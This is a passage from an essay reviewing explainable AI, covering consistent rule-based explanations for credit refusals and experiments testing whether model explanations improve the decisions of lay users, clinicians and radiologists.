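If Anna wants to know how to get a loan, much of this is irrelevant. She can only wait for her credit history to lengthen. Fewer applications would raise her score to 580, which is still too low, and the table contains no applicant for whom recent applications change the decision. Paying off her cards would raise her score to 630 and get her the loan, but the notice ranks card use below credit history. A loan officer with the SHAP chart might advise her against paying them off, because adding back the 50 points for card use gives only 600. Her score would actually rise by 80 points, because high card use lowers the score more when the credit history is short.

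The same notice could be relevant to a different problem. If Anna opened her first account ten years ago, she would know from the top line to check her credit record for a mistake.

The notice is also ambiguous. Anna cannot tell from it whether her history is too short or too long, or how long it would need to be. Two of her three reasons also apply to people the lender approved, since an applicant with a short history and many recent applications scores 630. If Anna knows such a person, she may conclude that the lender treated her unfairly.

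Even the order of the reasons depends on which customers the lender compares Anna with, and the notice does not mention that choice. Suppose the lender compares her with its typical customer, who has a short credit history but low card use and few recent applications. That customer scores 660, so SHAP now divides 110 points. Card use accounts for 80, recent applications for 30 and credit history for none. Credit history disappears from the notice, although neither Anna nor the model has changed. Each ranking is correct for its comparison group, so the "principal" reasons depend on the group the lender picks.

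The table contains one definite reason. The lender refuses everyone who has both a short history and high card use, and approves everyone else. A ranked list cannot express this rule because it cannot show that two features count only in combination.

### Rules that hold for every recorded case

A method by Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, would find this reason. They object to explanations that past decisions can contradict. A lender might tell one applicant that it refused her because her credit history was not longer than ten years, for example, although it had approved someone with a shorter one. They therefore require that a rule given to one applicant hold for every recorded case that meets it. For a rule *r*, a model *h*, an applicant *e* and a set *N* of recorded cases, this means

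$$r(x_e)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad \forall i\in N:\; r(x_i)=1 \rightarrow h(x_i)=h(x_e)$$

The first part, called relevance, means only that the rule applies to this applicant, not that it helps her. The second part is global consistency. Among rules that satisfy both, the method gives priority to those with few conditions and large support, which is the number of recorded cases that meet the rule.

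The method finds the shortest rule for Anna by looking for conditions that she meets and that together exclude every approved applicant. "Short history" and "high card use" each leave two approved applicants in the table, and "many recent applications" leaves three. "Short history and high card use" is the only pair that leaves none. The lender could then write that all past applicants with a history under three years and card use over 70% were refused, and say how many there were.

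With many features, this search is a set-cover problem, which is NP-hard, though commercial software can usually solve it at the size of a credit dataset. For numerical features, the method starts with the applicant's own values as thresholds, then loosens them to cover more people, stopping before the rule includes anyone with the opposite prediction.

Rudin and Shaposhnik tested the method on 9,871 home-equity credit applications released by the credit-scoring company FICO. The data have 23 features and record whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The researchers trained eight common types of model, including random forests and logistic regression, and generated 394,940 rules. These results are from the 2019 version of the paper; the final version appeared in 2023.

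| | Features converted to yes/no | Numerical features |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of conditions | Under 3 | 2.14 |
| Longer rules | 90% have 4 or fewer conditions | 95% have 3 or fewer |
| Average support | 778 cases | 1,020 cases |
| Support of 90% of rules | More than 17 cases | More than 29 cases |

One such rule appears in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). It covers 700 people who had an external risk estimate below 63 and were using more than 73% of their revolving credit. The model predicted a high risk of default for all of them. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) includes the same rule in a display for lenders and uses such rules to find similar past cases.

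The rules are short enough for a letter, but some have less support than the average suggests. With numerical features, about one rule in twenty covered 13 cases or fewer, and an applicant may not be convinced by learning that the model made the same prediction for 13 other people. The experiments measured only the rules and the computing time, not whether refused applicants understood the rules or found them useful.

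### Consistent rules and local explanations

A LIME explanation may not hold for applicants who differ from the one it describes, and anchors allow some exceptions. Rudin and Shaposhnik's explanations must hold for every case in the records, so a refused applicant cannot find a counterexample among the lender's past decisions.

Rules without exceptions can be difficult to find, as *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) notes, and they may have to be narrower. Suppose one rule is true of all 600 people who meet its conditions, and another is true of 85% of the 2,000 who meet its conditions. The broader rule describes a more general pattern, but 300 people could cite their own cases as exceptions. A lender that has to defend individual refusals would have good reason to prefer the narrower one.

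The guarantee also covers only recorded cases. Suppose nobody in the lender's records combined a short history with low card use. "Short history" alone would then be consistent with every recorded case, and the method would choose it for Anna because it is shorter. The next applicant with a short history and low card use would be approved, which would contradict the reason Anna received.

In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022) measured how often rules that explain a model's decisions fail when checked against every combination of feature values instead of recorded people only. On a standard income dataset, 97.4% of the rules from Rudin and Shaposhnik's method failed, as did about 87% of anchors. Rudin and Shaposhnik promise consistency only with past data, so this does not refute them, and some of the combinations may describe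 people who could not exist. But the failure rates are a strong reason not to present such a rule to applicants as the lender's policy.

Geng and colleagues instead use a counterfactual program that keeps the features in a rule fixed and changes anything else until the applicant is approved. If the program succeeds, the rule is inconsistent, and the features it changed become candidates for extra conditions. They also prove that when a rule holds for every possible case, any change that reverses the decision must alter at least one feature in the rule. From such a rule about credit history and card use, Anna could infer that making fewer applications will not be enough, but not that paying off her cards will be enough, since another rule in a more complicated model might still lead to a refusal.

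Consistency is only one part of fairness. Geng and colleagues think a consistent rule assures applicants of fairness because the lender treats everyone who meets it alike. But a lender that refused everyone from a particular neighbourhood would also be applying a consistent rule, and the applicants could still have a legitimate complaint.

A consistent rule may not describe how the model reached its decision. Rudin and Shaposhnik call their rules "summary-explanations" because a rule about credit history can be true of every recorded case even if the model ignores credit history. In the earlier ward example, "all patients over 60 were high-risk" would pass their test, although the model used only the ward. An American lender that sent out such a rule would describe its past decisions correctly but probably not give an accurate reason for the current one. Rudin and Shaposhnik intended the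 method for readable models, where the lender can check whether the model uses the features in the rule. With a black box, the lender would have to check by changing those features and running the model again before sending the letter.

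## Whether better explanations lead to better decisions

A lender can give an accurate reason for refusing a loan, and a hospital can complete a checklist, without improving the decisions of any loan officer or doctor. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to compare the errors people make when they receive advice with and without explanations. Many studies instead measure whether people understand or trust the model, and treat understanding or trust as a sign that their decisions will improve.

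### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Suppose a doctor has to choose between admission and discharge, and a model recommends one of the two. Her accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)\,r$$

where *p* is the share of cases in which the advice is right, *a* is the share of right advice she follows, and *r* is the share of wrong advice she rejects. Understanding and trust do not appear in the formula. They can improve her decisions only by raising *a* or *r*, and trust by itself will probably raise *a* and lower *r*, because a doctor who trusts the tool more will also follow more of its mistakes.

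In the invented example below, an explanation has this effect on a doctor and a fraud analyst. The doctor's model is right in 80% of cases. Only 20% of the payments flagged by the analyst's system are fraudulent.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Doctor's accuracy | Fraud analyst's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 85% | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| With explanation | 95% | 40% | 84% | 51% |

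The same change in behaviour helps the doctor but harms the analyst. If most of the advice in an experiment were correct and only overall accuracy were measured, the results would show an improvement even though the explanation had made people worse at catching mistakes.

When there are more than two possible answers, a person who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* counts these outcomes separately. Across 1,300 assessments of ear images, clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499. They then accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases and were correct in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were correct in only 33. Overall, clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the clinician had initially agreed with the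 AI, so at most 13 came from adopting a wrong AI diagnosis. Comparing these counts with and without an explanation would show where the explanation helped.

Some experiments measure only part of this. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before surgery made decisions before and after receiving advice. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with a SHAP chart. Greater acceptance improves decisions only if the advice is right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was accurate, so the experiment could measure *a* but not *r*.

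The same limit applies to a result in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of members of the public reading radiology reports. On questions that people tended to get wrong without help but that the AI answered correctly, 88.9% of final answers were correct with explanations and 76.4% without them. This is good evidence that explanations can persuade people to accept a correction, but it does not show whether they would also persuade people to accept an error.

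### Apartment prices and a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested all four outcomes in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a large early study comprising four experiments with 3,800 people, none of them recruited for their expertise. They presented the work at the CHI conference in 2021, before most of the clinical experiments described below.

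In the first experiment, 1,250 online workers in the United States estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bedrooms. Four groups also had a linear model, which gave each feature one fixed weight. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants either saw the weights or did not. A fifth group had no model. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment, so differences between the four groups with a model came from how the researchers presented it.

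After practising on ten apartments, participants worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $900,000, sees that it predicts $1.1 million, and then estimates the price at $1 million. Her simulation error is $200,000, and her deviation from the model is $100,000.

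People who saw two weights simulated the model best, while those who saw eight did worse than those who saw none. Showing the weights therefore helped only when there were few of them.

Being able to simulate the model did not improve people's decisions. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box (*p* = 0.5), though they reported slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than the people using it.

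The last two apartments tested whether people noticed mistakes. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and ignores the number of bedrooms, so it values a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than one of the same size with a single bathroom. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not (*p* = 0.003), even though the bathroom weight that caused the error was on their screens.

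The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and its real sale price was known. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model. In an analysis that the researchers had not planned in detail, people who saw the weights made larger errors than people who did not, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, and the main results were the same. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there would be a model. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

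$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here *u*₁ is the first estimate, *u*₂ is the final one and *m* is the model's prediction. A value of 1 means the person adopted the prediction, and 0.5 means the person moved halfway to it. The average value did not differ significantly between people who saw the two weights and people who used the eight-feature black box. This time, seeing the weights did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

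The fourth experiment tested that idea on 800 people, all using the two-feature model. Half saw a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who saw no warning, people who could see the model's weights again did worse on those apartments. People who saw the warning corrected the model's predictions more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

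Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd apartments. This is plausible when the model has eight weights but less obvious when it has two. Alternatively, seeing how the sum works may make an inflated price seem justified. The warning would help in either case, so the fourth experiment does not show which explanation is right.

The researchers had used the visible weights to find the model's weakness and design the unusual apartments. Like the developers who found the asthma problem in the pneumonia model, they had time to study the model and were looking for faults, while the participants were trying to price one apartment after another.

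### Clinicians and deliberately biased advice

Findings about apartment buyers may not apply to doctors, who know much more about their subject. The largest clinical experiment on this question tested whether explanations protect doctors from a biased model. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants used a case description and a chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure.

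Each clinician first judged two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three of those predictions came from a standard version of the model and three from a version the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions with or without image-based explanations. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

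| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Explanations recovered 2.3 of the points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they could have provided a modest benefit or done a small harm. Even at the top of that interval, clinicians would still be less accurate than they were without any AI.

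*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* cites a study of a psychiatric prescribing tool in which explanations did not protect users from intentionally poor recommendations. In the paper's own prescribing experiment, adding an explanation to the AI's suggestion did not significantly increase adherence. Several participants commented that the features in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible.

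*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* used deliberately extreme, unsafe recommendations. But each patient's explanation was the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so physicians could not have used it to tell the two apart. The experiment therefore tests medical judgement more than it tests explanations.

Expertise seems to give clinicians some protection against wrong AI advice. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that separated right from wrong advice. Wrong advice often made diagnoses worse, but experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it.

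Explanations of images have had small effects when the AI's advice contains no deliberate errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Only the first increase was statistically significant, according to the review.

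Dermatologists gained somewhat more in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025). The average of their sensitivity and specificity rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations added (*p* = 0.013). With explanations, 34 of the 76 participants improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse, though chance would produce some changes in both directions.

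### When a language model writes out its reasoning

The largest recent effect comes from written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, answering in free text. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw GPT-4 output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

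The table shows how accurate the advice was, how much it improved on working alone, and how often radiologists followed it. The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. For the list, "right" and "wrong" refer to its first diagnosis.

| Format | Advice right | Gain in accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
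| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Step-by-step reasoning also outperformed the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a plain diagnosis. The advantage over the plain diagnosis seems to come from radiologists following correct advice more often and receiving more of it, since the model was more accurate when it reasoned step by step.

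The researchers tried to remove this second advantage in two ways. A regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning (*p* = 0.016). When they kept only the patients for whom the model was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. This set excludes the patients for whom the format mattered most, so the result doesn't rule out a real benefit.

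The evidence about wrong advice is also limited. With step-by-step reasoning, the model was wrong about only four of the 20 patients, which gives 92 decisions by 23 radiologists. The list began with a wrong diagnosis for seven patients, so the formats gave wrong advice about different sets of patients. Some of those seven may have been harder to diagnose.

Nobody verified that the written reasoning described how GPT-4 reached its answers. Radiologists may have benefited anyway, because they could compare each step with the scan. A sentence about the shape of a lesion is useful if the lesion has that shape, however the model reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation might thus improve a decision by serving as a second opinion. The radiologists rated the formats similarly helpful, so their ratings would not have revealed any difference between them.

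### Matching the explanation to the task

Comparing formats shows which one did better but not why, because the list and the step-by-step reasoning differ in how many diagnoses they contain, how they justify those diagnoses and how often they are right. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) therefore varied properties of explanations directly in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*.

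Their explanations consist of one weight per feature. They compared sparse explanations, in which many weights are zero, with robust ones, which hardly change between similar cases. For an input *x* with weights *w*, the measure of instability is

$$\max_{\|x-x'\|\leq r}\frac{\|w-w'\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

where *x*′ is any input within a distance *r* and *w*′ is its explanation. If two patients differ by 0.1 and their weights differ by 0.5, the ratio is 5. A perfectly robust explanation has a ratio of 0, because the weights do not change at all.

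An explanation full of zeros would be perfectly sparse and useless. The researchers therefore looked for the most faithful weights that still had the required property:

$$\min_{w}\;\text{faithfulness loss}(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{property loss}(w)=0$$

The explanations were sparse, robust, both, or neither. Those with neither property are the most faithful because nothing constrains them. For one model with four features, the sparse weights were (−4, 0, 0, 2) for one case and (0, −1, 0, 0.5) for another. The robust weights were the same for both cases.

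To avoid testing every combination on people, Nofshin and colleagues first ran the study on simulated users, decision trees with at most two levels. One version could use only the two largest weights, to imitate a person with limited attention. The researchers then tested the predictions on people, using imaginary aliens, as Lage and colleagues had. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left about ten people per group.

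| Task | Predicted best | Result for all participants | Result for the better half of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect whether a doctor used a forbidden feature | Most faithful | Beat all three others | Same |
| Say whether a change would raise or lower a score | Robust | Clearly beat only sparse | Beat all three others |
| Predict the output | Most faithful and sparse, equally | Most faithful beat only sparse and robust combined | Most faithful also beat robust |
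| Predict the output under time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences | Sparse beat most faithful |

The results make sense for each task. Someone looking for a forbidden feature needs to see even small weights, which a sparse explanation may set to zero. Someone asking how changing a feature would affect the output needs the general trend. Suppose a risk score rises with age overall but falls slightly around 60. A faithful local explanation for a 60-year-old would indicate that age lowers the score, and a reader who applied it to a 70-year-old would be wrong.

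Of the 17 differences that the simulation predicted, seven appeared among all participants and 13 among the better half. The second figure is weaker evidence because the researchers selected the better half by their scores on the same test. They had also chosen many of the test questions because the simulated users got them right with the predicted best explanation and wrong with others. The study therefore shows that such differences can occur, but not how often they would matter in ordinary cases.

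Nobody in the study had to accept or reject a model's advice. The forbidden-feature task is still close to a real decision, since a bank's compliance officer might have to determine whether a model used gender. The officer's job is to understand the model, so a faithful explanation can directly improve her decision.

### Wrong criteria or poor explanations?

These experiments could mean that the criteria measure the wrong thing, and the apartment study is the best evidence for that reading. The model had two visible weights, so a person could see how much a bathroom on its own added to the predicted price (modularity) and work out the prediction for any apartment (simulatability). One formula covered every case (unambiguity), and because that formula was the model itself, the explanation was completely faithful. Participants simulated the model better, but they followed its predictions no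 more closely and were worse at noticing its mistakes.

The radiology experiment also supports this reading, since diagnoses were better with written reasoning even though its fidelity was unknown. *To explain or not to explain?* reviews the argument that health professionals care less about how a system produced its output than about whether the system performs well and has been validated.

The other reading is that most experiments tested explanations that did not meet the criteria, which is a reasonable account of the clinical results. Image heat maps do poorly on simulatability and unambiguity, and their fidelity is often doubtful. The explanations in the eye-tracking study could not distinguish safe from unsafe advice. Wysocki and colleagues had also judged that the explanation in the CORONET experiment did not meet two of the four criteria. When such explanations fail to help, we learn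 little about the effect of explanations that meet all four.

The apartment study cannot be dismissed this way unless its display failed on relevance, which it arguably did. Participants had to decide whether a price suited a particular apartment, and the useful fact was that the model ignored the mismatch between bedrooms and bathrooms. The weights implied this, but only the red warning drew attention to the mismatch, and the warning improved people's estimates. It described the apartment and did not explain how the model worked.

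This defence can become circular. If "relevant" means "improves the decision", every explanation that fails to improve a decision is irrelevant by definition, and no experiment could count against the criterion. To avoid this, researchers would have to state beforehand which mistake users need to catch and what information would reveal it, then test whether an explanation containing that information improves decisions.

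Choosing between the two readings also requires experiments that vary one criterion and hold the others fixed, and there are few of these. Nofshin and colleagues name three earlier ones: the apartment study, which isolated the number of features, the alien experiments by Lage and colleagues, which isolated complexity, and a study by Nguyen, which isolated faithfulness. All three measured how well people could predict or check a model's output. By Nofshin and colleagues' description, only the apartment study also asked people to make a decision of their own.

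| Criterion | Closest experimental test | What it shows about decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | None of these experiments varied it alone | Nothing directly |
| Relevance | The warning about unusual apartments | Better correction of wrong predictions, but the warning did not explain the model |
| Simulatability | Two or eight visible weights, with the same predictions | Better simulation without closer following of good predictions |
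| Unambiguity | Robust explanations in the alien study, which give similar cases similar reasons | Better answers to "what if" questions, with no advice to accept or reject |
| Fidelity | The most faithful explanations in the alien study | Better detection of a forbidden feature |

Even the apartment study did not completely isolate simulatability. The eight-weight model also gave people more to read than the two-weight model, and its puzzling negative weight for the total number of rooms may have made it look wrong.

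A study design from diabetes care comes closer to isolating the effect of an explanation's content. For *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers gave clinicians the AI's recommended insulin dose with a faulty explanation, made by shuffling the features and their contributions, and did not tell them it was faulty. If clinicians decide equally well with real and shuffled explanations of the same advice, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

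However, shuffling changes the explanations' plausibility as well as their fidelity. Experts removed any shuffled explanations that matched a plausible clinical situation, so an attentive doctor could have noticed that something was wrong. A harder test would use plausible but false explanations, like the surrogate based on patients' age when the model used only their ward. Doctors would then have no medical reason to doubt the explanation, and the experiment would show whether fidelity affects decisions when users cannot tell that it is missing.
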